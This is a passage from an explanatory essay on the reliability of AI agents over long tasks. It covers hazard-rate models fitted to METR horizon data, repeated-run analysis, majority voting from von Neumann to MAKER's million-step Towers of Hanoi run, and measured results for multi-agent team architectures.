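Here $c$ sets the time scale. If $k = 1$, the hazard is constant. If $k$ is greater than 1, the hazard rises as the task goes on, as with a machine part that wears out. If $k$ is less than 1, the hazard declines, so an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton estimated that $k$ is between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. The estimates for models fit the early 80% horizons well, because a 50% horizon four to six times as long as the 80% horizon corresponds to a $k$ between 0.63 and 0.82.

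This persuaded Ord to stop assuming a constant hazard by default. His main reason, given in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), was that every model's estimate of $k$ was significantly below 1. He noted that $k$ had changed little over the years. Newer models had a lower hazard at every point in a task, but their hazard didn't decline any faster than that of older models.

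People's lower shape parameter means that their success rate falls more slowly than agents' does as tasks get longer. Ord had already noticed this in 2025. People in METR's data had about a 50% success rate on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would leave them with about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. People may be better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes. The slower decline could also come from combining people of different abilities in the data, because the strong ones still succeed at lengths where the weak ones almost always fail.

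The choice of curve has practical consequences when someone needs high reliability. METR uses a log-logistic curve,

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success declines. The next table compares the three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success rate on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
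| Constant hazard | 3 hours 13 minutes | 9 minutes | 6% |
| Weibull, $k = 0.6$ | 1 hour 31 minutes | 31 seconds | 20% |
| Log-logistic, $\beta = 0.8$ | 1 hour 46 minutes | 2 minutes | 25% |

The last two curves are hard to tell apart near the middle, where most of the data are, but they predict very different horizons at 99% reliability. In Ord's comparison on METR's data, the Weibull curve put the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what the log-logistic curve predicted. The log-logistic curve fits slightly better, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. He concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizons with any confidence. METR doesn't report them, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

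### Tasks of unequal difficulty

The hazard curve can decline even if no agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Hamilton's fit doesn't rule it out. Suppose half the tasks of any length are easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The hazard is constant within every task.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Prediction from the one-hour average, with a constant hazard |
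|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 50% | 71% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 25% | 55% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% | 6% |

The average falls more slowly than it would under a constant hazard, because almost all the long tasks that succeed are easy ones. A Weibull curve through the averages for one hour and eight hours has a shape parameter of 0.67. This is within Hamilton's range, although neither kind of task has a declining hazard.

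Zhao (2026) proves in a November preprint, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, that this problem is general. If the average success rate follows a Weibull curve with shape 0.6, the hazard within each task could have any shape of 0.6 or more, so it could be declining, constant or rising, given the right mixture of easy and hard tasks. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard, but a Weibull fit to the results gave a shape of 0.53.

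The same is true of METR's log-logistic curve, where $\beta$ corresponds to the lower limit. For that curve, the 80% horizon is $4^{-1/\beta}$ times the 50% horizon, so $\beta$ is at most 1 whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. A fourfold, sixfold or tenfold gap is therefore compatible with a constant hazard in every task. Ord's predicted ratio of one third fails for the average over tasks, but that isn't evidence that hazards decline within tasks.

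Evidence suggests that tasks do differ this much. Kwa and colleagues say that tasks with the same human time vary widely in difficulty for models. In OpenAI's data, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was a little over two hours at the time. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

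### When two runs both succeed

Zhao solves this by looking at repeated runs of the same task. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability $q$, it succeeds in both of two independent runs with probability $q^2$. Averaging $q^2$ over all tasks of a given length gives a second curve, which lies below the curve for single runs. The distance between the two curves provides information about the hazard that can't be obtained from the single-run curve alone.

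With a constant hazard, two runs of a one-hour task expose the agent to as much risk as one run of a two-hour task. The chance that both short runs succeed therefore equals the chance that a single run succeeds on a task twice as long. This is true for each kind of task, so it remains true for any mixture, provided that the mixture is the same at every length. The easy and hard tasks from the previous example show this:

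| Task length | One run succeeds | Two runs both succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 71% | 55% |
| 2 hours | 55% | 38% |
| 4 hours | 38% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 13% |

Each number in the last column is the same as the single-run figure one row down. If the hazard declined within each task, a two-hour run would carry less risk than two one-hour runs, and the matching single-run figure would be further down the table. It would be less far down if the hazard rose. For a Weibull hazard with shape $k$, the matching task is $2^{1/k}$ times as long, which is 3.2 times for $k = 0.6$, 2 for $k = 1$ and 1.4 for $k = 2$.

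A rough calculation from METR's description of GPT-5 illustrates the method. If the tasks with mixed results succeed half the time, a single run succeeds on 50% of all tasks, and two runs both succeed on about 42% (the third of tasks on which GPT-5 consistently succeeds, plus a quarter of the third with mixed results). Zhao's fitted curve for GPT-5 on the same version of METR's test falls to 42% at a task length only about 1.35 times the 50% horizon, whereas a constant hazard would require a factor of 2. The two runs have the same outcome too often for a constant hazard, let alone a declining one.

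Zhao applied the method to METR's two public sets of results, from an older suite of 170 tasks and a newer one of 228. The newer suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 (METR, 2026). Runs that start together can fail together because of problems such as a server fault, which would make their results agree more often. Zhao therefore repeated the comparison using only runs from different batches, at least an hour apart. The table counts the leading models (those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes) whose 95% confidence interval lies entirely in the range that indicates a rising hazard.

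| Runs and tasks compared | Older suite | Newer suite |
|---|---|---|
| Runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| All runs, only tasks that people were timed on | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| All runs, only tasks with estimated times | Not available | 0 of 6 |

In the main analyses, no model's interval lies entirely in the range that indicates a declining hazard. Zhao describes this as a failure to find a decline, which is weaker than evidence against one. On the older suite, the hazard even appeared to be rising for all five leading models (o3, o4-mini, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max).

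The results from the newer suite are less clear. The apparent rise disappears for every leading model when the analysis uses only tasks with measured human times, or only tasks with estimated times. This is partly because smaller samples give wider intervals. But the typical estimate also moves closer to a constant hazard in both cases, so the mixture of tasks may be producing the apparent rise. The suites share 155 tasks, so agreement between them wouldn't be independent confirmation.

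All of these results rest on assumptions that the data can't verify:

- Runs of the same task have to be independent, or at least runs from different batches do. A fault that affected every batch would make the hazard seem to rise.
- The mixture of easy and hard tasks has to be the same at every length. If long tasks include more hopeless ones, the comparison between lengths breaks down.
- The choice of which tasks to run again can't depend on difficulty in a way that changes with length.
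- The success rate across tasks has to follow a log-logistic curve.
- A two-hour task has to behave like the first two hours of a longer task.

Without the last assumption, a "rising hazard" means only that the likelihood of failure grows faster than the time a human needs for the task. An eight-hour task might require a difficult idea that no two-hour task requires, even if the agent is no more likely to slip up in its eighth hour than in its first. This explanation seems at least as plausible as the agent becoming less reliable during the task, and METR's data can't distinguish between the two because nobody has observed the same task at several lengths.

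Zhao reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematics, coding and drafting, and reports checking the proofs and results. The central argument about two runs is short enough to check by hand. The data analysis has more steps where mistakes could go unnoticed, so it would benefit from independent repetition. Zhao's paper also includes a related result that agrees with its findings. Merlet Echavarría found that the 50% horizon for succeeding four times in a row was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for succeeding once, whereas it would be four times shorter under a constant hazard.

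### Making the same task longer

Laboratory tasks can avoid unequal difficulty, because an experimenter can make a task longer without making any step harder. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a task that used a dictionary assigning a number to each word. On each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. It needed no plan or outside knowledge, and the hundredth turn required the same work as the first.

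Models that were almost perfect on the first turn still became less accurate as the run went on, though larger models stayed accurate for more turns. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated its total correctly, even if an earlier mistake had made the total wrong, so the decline wasn't just due to old errors being carried forward.

To find the cause, they edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then tested the model on a later turn. Accuracy late in the run was lower even when the record contained no errors, so length alone reduced it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. A language model continues the text in front of it, so a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

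Larger models were less affected by length alone but were still prone to self-conditioning. Models that reasoned at length before answering were not prone to it and could carry out many more steps. Since most leading agents now reason this way, self-conditioning may be a smaller problem for them than the original results suggest. Adding up numbers is also far simpler than agents' usual work, and it offers no natural point for an agent to notice that something has gone wrong.

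In *A quantitative study of sustained focus in large language models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), models also repeated a simple operation, such as replacing letters in a string or adding integers. Beyond a certain length, the chance of a perfect answer dropped much more sharply than the exponential decline, $p^s$, expected if each repetition were independent. In both experiments, the hazard rose with length even though no step was harder than the one before.

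That doesn't show what happens in realistic tasks, where an agent may finish the hard part early or be able to test its work. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's later o1 model. In 12 of the GPT-4 runs and 2 of the o1 runs, the model repeated an action that had already failed. Models were therefore already getting better at recovering from errors by early 2025, and recovery works against any tendency for the hazard to rise.

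### Which success rate to multiply

If one error ruins the job, self-conditioning doesn't change the chain's chance of success, because it starts only after the first error. It does, however, lower the measured value of $p$ in the simple product if steps after that error are counted. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of steps until its first error and on 5% of steps afterwards. Its chance of getting 50 steps right is $0.99^{50}$, or 61%. But its average success rate over all the steps in such runs is about 98.2%, and raising that figure to the power of 50 gives only 40%.

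The opposite mistake is to measure $p$ on short tasks when accuracy declines with length. Suppose an agent does a ten-minute piece of work correctly 90% of the time, and a job needs 12 such pieces. If the success rate stays at 90%, the whole job succeeds 28% of the time. If the rate drops by one percentage point with each piece, even when the record contains no errors, the job succeeds only 13% of the time. An orchestrator might avoid some of this decline by giving each piece to an agent with an empty record, although that agent would lack information that the earlier agents had.

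Differences in difficulty, by contrast, raise the success rate, but only if they apply to the whole job. If each of the 12 pieces is easy or hard independently of the others, the job succeeds 28% of the time. If half the jobs consist entirely of pieces with a 99% success rate and half of pieces with an 81% success rate, 48% of jobs succeed. METR's tasks are closer to the second case, because METR excludes work that people could split into unrelated pieces. It wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task.

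The agents in the financial-report example may also have trouble with the same filings, since a badly scanned filing causes problems for both the agent that extracts the figures and the agent that looks for trends in them. If so, the team will produce correct reports more than 36% of the time but will keep failing on the same few companies.

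## How repetition and checking change the result of a chain

A chain of ten steps with a 90% success rate per step succeeds only 35% of the time if the system attempts each step once. A system with three times the computing budget can repeat the work, and the benefit depends on what it repeats and how it chooses among the results. Suppose the attempts are independent and each step has only two possible answers.

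| Arrangement | Chance that all ten steps are right |
|---|---|
| One attempt at each step | 35% |
| Three attempts at the whole chain, and a perfect checker picks a correct one | 72% |
| Three attempts at each step, and the majority answer wins | 75% |
| Three attempts at each step, and a perfect checker picks a correct one | 99% |

The last three arrangements use the same number of attempts. Repeating single steps works better than repeating the whole chain because a mistake wastes one step instead of ten. Voting at every step does slightly better than a perfect check at the end, even though voting doesn't require anyone to recognise a right answer.

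### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

John von Neumann's 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (published in 1956), examined how a machine could work reliably if every one of its parts sometimes failed. His basic method runs three copies of a machine on the same input and feeds their outputs into a "majority organ", which passes on whatever at least two of them agree on. If each copy is wrong with probability $\eta$, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are wrong is $3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3$. When each copy is wrong 10% of the time, this chance is 2.8%.

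Engineers call this a 2-out-of-3 system. If $n$ independent components each work with probability $p$, the chance that at least $r$ of them work is

$$\sum_{i=r}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}$$

When a question has two possible answers, a majority vote is the case in which $r$ is just over half of $n$.

| Success rate of one voter | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99.97% | Almost 100% |
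| 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |

Voting strengthens whatever tendency the voters already have. If there are two possible answers and each voter is right 40% of the time, a majority vote will be right less often than a single voter. With more than two answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes, but voters must be more likely to choose it than any other answer. Suppose each voter is right 40% of the time. If the other 60% of votes are split equally among six wrong answers, a large enough vote will almost always pick the right one. If 45% of votes go to the same wrong answer, the vote will almost always pick that one.

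The majority organ can fail too. If it reverses its output with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance of a wrong result is

$$\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3)$$

If the voting organ itself fails 1% of the time, the error rate rises from 2.8% to 3.7%. When one round of voting feeds into the next, the error rate settles at around 10% if each organ fails 8% of the time, but drifts towards 50% if each fails one time in six or more. These figures apply to the most favourable case, in which all three inputs should agree. Von Neumann's general method for building any network required a failure rate below 0.73% and roughly tripled the number of components with each extra layer. A network ten layers deep would need about 59,000 components, and he called the procedure impractical.

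If a machine's output comes from a single final component, the machine can't be more reliable than that component. Von Neumann avoided this limit by carrying each signal on a bundle of many lines and reading it as "yes" only if nearly all of them were active. In an agent system, the limit matters if a language model writes the final answer, but hardly matters if an ordinary program counts votes, because such a program almost never miscounts.

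### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied voting to a very long chain, and their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The disks start in a stack on one of three pegs, and the player has to move the stack to another peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $D$ disks takes $2^D - 1$ moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier experiments, leading models could usually write out the solution for five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more disks.

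MAKER gives each move to a separate agent, which is a single call to a language model. The agent receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returns the next move and the resulting position. It doesn't receive earlier agents' reasoning, which could confuse it.

Several agents attempt the same move, and MAKER collects their answers until one is $k$ votes ahead of every other. Suppose a right answer with probability $p$ competes with a single wrong answer. For any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, there is a mirror image in which the wrong answer wins. The two sequences differ only by the $k$ votes of the winning margin, so the first is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as the second. The right answer therefore wins with probability

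$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

and a chain of $s$ steps succeeds with that probability raised to the power of $s$. For 1,048,575 steps and a model that is right 99% of the time, the results are as follows.

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong decision at one step | Chance of a perfect run | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero | 2.0 |
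| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Increasing the required lead from 3 votes to 4 takes about a third more computing and raises the chance of a perfect run from less than half to 99%, with the same model. Each extra vote of lead cuts the error rate per step by a factor of 99, so a lead of 5 would give the same 99% chance on a chain of about 100 million steps. Weaker models need many more votes. For a 95% chance of a perfect run, a model that is right 90% of the time needs a lead of 8 and about 10 votes per step, and one that is right 60% of the time needs a lead of 42 and about 210 votes per step.

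Agents have to vote on small pieces of the task. If each agent made 1,000 moves at a time with a 99% success rate per move, two agents would rarely produce the same list of moves, and Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula implies that the run would cost more than 10,000 times as much.

MAKER also checks answers by discarding those that are too long or in the wrong format and asking another agent instead. A check that catches a fraction $d$ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction $f$ of right ones multiplies the odds that a surviving answer is right by $(1-f)/(1-d)$. Catching 99% of errors without rejecting any right answers would raise the odds about as much as requiring one more vote of lead does for the model that is right 99% of the time.

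MAKER's check is much weaker than that. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (the word fragments that models process) were still right around 90% of the time, compared with roughly 99.9% for shorter ones. Few answers were that long, so discarding them hardly changed the average success rate. The check helped by reducing shared errors. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on no more than one or two steps in the whole run. There were many more such steps when a program tried to repair badly formatted answers, and fewer when MAKER discarded those answers.

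For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of 3 and gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering. In tests on a sample of steps, small models of this kind had made about as few errors as some more advanced ones and cost far less. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. This was only one run, but if each step counts as a separate trial, the result implies, with 95% confidence, that voting goes wrong on fewer than about three steps in a million for this puzzle.

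One step, number 10,241, came close to going wrong. It took 18 votes because some agents read a list of disks from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk of a stack for the top one. In the published samples, two of these agents chose the same illegal move but wrote the resulting position differently, so their votes counted towards different answers. The right answer would probably have won even if those votes had been combined, because its lead grew with extra samples.

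### What the puzzle made easy

Meyerson and colleagues told every agent the strategy, and the puzzle's rules already divide the task into moves. The agents therefore didn't have to work out the steps, which is the hardest part of many real projects. The researchers reply that they set out to measure whether models can carry out a plan, separately from whether models can devise one.

They also ran a small experiment in which agents had to find the steps themselves. Some agents proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, others voted on the proposals, and the process repeated several levels deep. With enough votes, the system multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers without error and reached 95% accuracy on six-digit numbers, well above the accuracy of a single agent. This only partly answers the objection, because school textbooks teach methods for splitting up a multiplication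 but not for splitting up most other work.

Voting also requires answers that a program can compare. This is easy in Towers of Hanoi, where two correct moves are identical, but two good summaries of a company filing may not share a sentence. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether two answers are equivalent. Counting the votes would then be as prone to error as producing the answers, and von Neumann's limits on the majority organ would start to matter. The known solution to Towers of Hanoi also let the researchers measure $p$ and choose $k$ before paying for the full run.

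The other common complaint is that a short program solves the puzzle perfectly. Meyerson and colleagues answer that they use the puzzle to test long sequences of dependent steps, not to find its solution. That is a fair defence of the experiment but a weaker defence of the method as a practical tool, because steps that a small model gets right 99.9% of the time are often simple enough to program.

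### Errors that every agent shares

The formula for a winning lead assumes that each new vote adds new evidence. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single cause disables several backups at once, such as a flood in the basement that holds both of a building's emergency pumps. For agents, the shared cause could be a misleading instruction, a corrupted file or a mistake that the underlying model always makes. Von Neumann assumed independent failures for simplicity but said that dependent ones would be "a good deal more realistic".

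If all agents give the same wrong answer on a fraction $c$ of steps, voting cannot raise the success rate of a chain of $s$ steps above $(1-c)^s$. The next table is for a chain of 1,000 steps and agents that are wrong on 1% of steps. The first column gives the share of those errors shared by all agents.

| Shared errors | One vote | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004% | 90% | 99.9% | 100% |
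| 1% of errors | 0.004% | 82% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% of errors | 0.004% | 34% | 37% | 37% |

In the last row, the agents share an error on only one step in 1,000, which is enough to make a chain of this length fail more often than not. In a chain of a million steps, a shared error on even one step in a million would limit the chance of success to about 35%.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a much shorter chain on which voting fails. The chain comes from Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of coloured pieces swap places along a row by sliding and jumping. As in MAKER, the researchers supplied the strategy and used a separate call for each move. The table shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 50 runs with each method. "Lookahead" is the researchers' own method.

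| Pieces of each colour | Moves | One vote per step | Lead of 3 | Lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

The voting rule that got through a million moves of one puzzle failed within 200 moves of another. On most steps o4-mini was almost always right, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. Extra votes make errors on such a step more likely. If the right answer gets 45% of the votes and one wrong answer gets 55%, requiring a lead of 3 votes picks the right answer 35% of the time, and requiring a lead of 10 picks it only 12% of the time. One such step limits the whole chain's success rate to the same percentage, however good the other steps are.

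On two of the hardest steps, the usual mistake was to drop one piece from a long row of identical ones, which left the board one square short. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that discarding suspect answers, as MAKER does, would catch errors that a model is confident about. It probably would catch this one, because MAKER's program for Towers of Hanoi already rejects any position with a missing or duplicate disk, and a similar program could count the squares on a board. But someone has to devise the right check for each task, and an error that leaves the board looking normal would still go undetected.

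Their own remedy is to have agents predict eight moves instead of one whenever their single-move answers disagree. The system collects these longer predictions from both the current position and the one before, keeps only those consistent with the moves already made, and takes a vote on the next move. Predicting where a move leads may help an agent notice a mistake. With 13 pieces of each colour, this method used nearly five times as many tokens as ordinary voting. If the agents all give the same wrong answer, the system accepts it without running the longer predictions.

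The hard steps differed between models, so a vote among different models might get steps right that a vote among copies of one model would get wrong, however many copies were used. But the tests of coverage showed that different models share more errors than chance would predict. Pushkin and Abbé suggest mixing models but didn't test it.

### Fresh agents or one agent that continues

MAKER uses a new agent for every step. That would be a poor choice if agents became less likely to fail as a task went on, since each new agent would start again at the riskiest point. Suppose a plan takes 160 hours of human working time, and agents have a 50% horizon of 40 hours. Either one agent attempts the whole plan, or ten fresh agents do 16 hours each and all of them have to succeed. The Weibull curve gives these results:

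| Hazard | One agent | Ten fresh agents |
|---|---|---|
| Declining (shape 0.7) | 16% | 3% |
| Constant (shape 1) | 6% | 6% |
| Rising (shape 1.3) | 1.5% | 12% |

Dividing the work equally among $n$ agents raises the success rate to the power $n^{1-a}$, where $a$ is the shape. With ten agents and a shape of 0.7, this roughly squares the success rate.

The case against fresh agents depends on the hazard declining within each task, and the analysis of repeated runs did not find such a decline. It also assumes that a new agent knows nothing the last one learned, but good notes could reduce the new agent's early risk.

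Most importantly, the calculation leaves out checking. Suppose a reliable test after each 16-hour piece shows whether it worked, and another agent repeats the piece if it didn't. Even with the declining hazard, each piece succeeds 69% of the time, so the plan takes about 230 hours of work on average. If each agent instead attempts the whole plan alone until one succeeds, the average is about 1,000 hours, assuming failed attempts run to the end. Fresh agents are therefore a good idea when the pieces are easy to test, but not when nobody can tell whether a piece is right until the whole plan is finished.

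Pushkin and Abbé's experiments support both sides. Separate calls for each move generally worked better than asking the model for many moves at once. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better on the longer puzzles when it could make as many moves as it liked before handing over. On its hardest step with 15 pieces of each colour, it was right half the time if it started there, 74% of the time if it started one move earlier, and every time if it started two moves earlier. Part of the difficulty for this model therefore came from having to start at that step.

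These puzzles are also unusually easy to hand over, because the current position contains everything the next agent needs. Half-finished software, by contrast, doesn't show why its author rejected other designs, so a new agent may well try them again.

### When there are no votes to count

Some work from 2026 tries to combine repeated attempts at open-ended tasks, where no two answers match. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), one agent merges several candidate answers to the same question. Unlike in majority voting, the agent is instructed to give one candidate that covers an important aspect well more weight than many that leave it out. When candidates conflict, it is instructed to work out which is more accurate and commit to that one instead of averaging them.

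Merging the candidates is closer to the coverage rule than to a vote. It can keep a correct point that only one agent found, but it can also keep a mistake that only one agent made, which a vote would have removed. The merging agent has to support its claims with sources it has retrieved, which should catch some of those mistakes. But every answer still passes through that one agent at the end, so if it spoils 5% of otherwise good answers, adding more candidates won't fix those.

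A theoretical paper, *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), treats MAKER as an example of the general principle of dividing a task finely and cross-checking each piece. Its mathematics covers "erasures", failures in which a message is missing rather than wrong. If three agents each have a 60% success rate and return nothing when they fail, at least one gives an answer 94% of the time, and any answer given is correct. If they give the same wrong answer whenever they fail, a majority vote is right only 65% of the time. The paper excludes general debate between language models because debaters can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

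An agent can also use extra attempts to revise its own work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that revision can reinforce a wrong diagnosis unless the agent gets feedback that distinguishes correct work from incorrect work. A software test that fails on a particular line provides such feedback. An agent that misreads a filing and is only told to look again gets none, so it may repeat the mistake.

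## Which rule fits measured multi-agent results

The four rules leave out the cost of working together. Steiner's equation for human groups includes it:

$$\text{actual performance} = \text{potential performance} - \text{process losses}$$

An agent system's potential is the performance that a combination rule predicts. Agents lose performance in at least three ways. An agent that hands over its work has to compress what it has seen into a message, and it may drop a detail that the next agent needs. Two agents may do the same work. And if the computing budget is fixed, every message leaves less computation for the task.

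A low team score can't show which rule is right, because any rule fits it if the loss in the equation is large enough. If an agent succeeds 57% of the time alone and a team of three copies scores 28%, the loss is 29 percentage points under the strongest-member rule and 64 points under the coverage rule, which predicts 92% for independent attempts. But losses can't be negative, so a rule is wrong if a team reliably scores above its prediction.

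### Five ways to organise the same models

Kim and colleagues, who tested the mixed teams of strong and weak models, also ran a much broader comparison of teams with single agents. The 260 configurations in the 2026 revision of their study cover nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, six benchmarks and five architectures, or ways of organising the agents:

- A single agent works alone.
- In an independent team, three agents work without communicating, and an aggregator joins their outputs together without comparing them.
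- In a decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs three sub-agents for up to five rounds.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, and its sub-agents can also send each other some messages.

The benchmarks are Finance Agent (questions for a junior analyst), BrowseComp-Plus (research across several websites), WorkBench (office tasks such as managing email and calendars, with 16 tools), SWE-bench Verified (fixing software issues), Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft). The table gives averages across the models, with changes relative to the single agent in brackets.

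| Benchmark | Single agent | Best reported team | Worst reported team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 34.9% | Centralised, 63.1% (+80.8%) | Independent, about 55% (+57%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | Decentralised, 34.7% (+9.2%) | Independent, about 21% (−35%) |
| WorkBench | 62.9% | Decentralised, 66.4% (+5.6%) | Independent, about 56% (−11%) |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+1.7%) | Centralised, 27.8% (−19.2%) |
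| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2.1%) | Independent, 44.4% (−14.9%) |
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39.1%) | Independent, 17.0% (−70.0%) |

The average change over all teams and benchmarks is −0.3%, but the standard deviation is 37.5 percentage points, so the average is almost useless for predicting how any particular team will do.

To explain the contrast between the top and bottom rows, Kim and colleagues read records of individual runs. In one PlanCraft task, a single agent took three turns to look up the recipe for a diorite wall, move the diorite into position and craft the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. But looking up the recipe takes one step, and every agent can see the inventory, so only the third agent's job was necessary. The team spent much of its budget on messages about the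 task.

In Finance Agent, a single agent worked through news and company filings one after another and examined none of them in depth. A centralised team gave news and regulation to one agent, filings to another and effects on the company's operations to a third, and the orchestrator combined their findings. These are separate questions, so each agent could do useful work without waiting for the others.

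### Were the budgets equal?

Kim and colleagues say they gave single agents and teams the same computing budget, but some of their figures are hard to reconcile with this. Single agents had a maximum of 10 iterations, while three sub-agents with three iterations in each of five rounds could have up to 45. Single agents and centralised teams succeeded about equally often on average (46.6% and 46.3%), yet the single agents had 3.1 times as many successes per thousand tokens. If both had used the same number of tokens, their successes per thousand tokens would be nearly equal.

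Some of the gain on Finance Agent may therefore come from extra computing. The losses on PlanCraft are harder to explain that way, since the teams there probably had more computing available and still did worse. Outside the laboratory, the increase in computing can be even larger. Kim and colleagues cite a figure of 15 times as many tokens from Anthropic's 2025 account of its own multi-agent research system.

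### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. Results on PlanCraft and SWE-bench Verified fit this pattern, but those on WorkBench don't, because debating teams improved on the single agent's 62.9%. A lower single-agent success rate doesn't guarantee that adding agents will help. On Terminal-Bench, the success rate of centralised teams was almost a fifth lower than the single agent's 34.4%.

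The threshold comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 configurations. In that formula, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236\,z$$

where $z$ is the single-agent baseline, measured in standard deviations above its average. The effect reaches zero at $z = 0.17$, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%. This is less precise than it looks. The 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the second number were exact, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average baseline to 0.7 above it.

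The second number is also uncertain, because it is statistically significant in an ordinary analysis (p = 0.004) but not in one that allows for results from the same benchmark being related (p = 0.105). Kim and colleagues say that their saturation finding holds in this stricter analysis, but the coefficient that remains significant is the one for the baseline itself. That coefficient is positive, so systems tend to do well on tasks that single agents do well on. It doesn't show that adding agents helps less on those tasks.

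Chance could produce some of the apparent saturation. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench used only 20 tasks each, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. If a single agent gets lucky on those tasks, its team will probably score lower even if teamwork does no harm. The threshold did match the results for 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on those two test sets. The general idea is also plausible, since a team has less room to improve when one agent already does well, but the evidence is too weak to treat 45% as a boundary.

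The regression predicts only moderately well, and detailed measures of coordination add very little to the prediction. The full version has 20 parameters. Its cross-validated R², the share of variation it explains in configurations left out of the fitting, is 0.373, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between parts of the data. A version with 4 parameters, which uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360. It also scores slightly better on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters (−238.8 against −236.3, where lower is better).

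The regression does better at choosing an architecture. It picked the best one for 87% of configurations left out of the fitting, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a version that uses only the model's ability. But it chose wrongly for all three newer models that Kim and colleagues tried on BrowseComp-Plus (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash). It predicted that the hybrid team would be best for each model, with a score of 56%. Hybrid teams actually scored between 39% and 44%, and for each model a centralised or decentralised team did better.

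### A 17-fold increase in what?

The study reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, while centralised teams amplify them 4.4 times. The first figure can't mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as single agents. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, so a team that failed on every task would fail only 1.9 times as often.

The 17.2 is a trace-level measure. Kim and colleagues estimate it from the tokens in the records of each run, and it represents extra work that arises from failures of coordination. For failed tasks, they use a simpler ratio:

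$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{\text{team's failure rate}}{\text{single agent's failure rate}}$$

They put this at about 1.1 to 1.3. For independent teams, the average success rates give 63.0 / 53.4, or 1.18.

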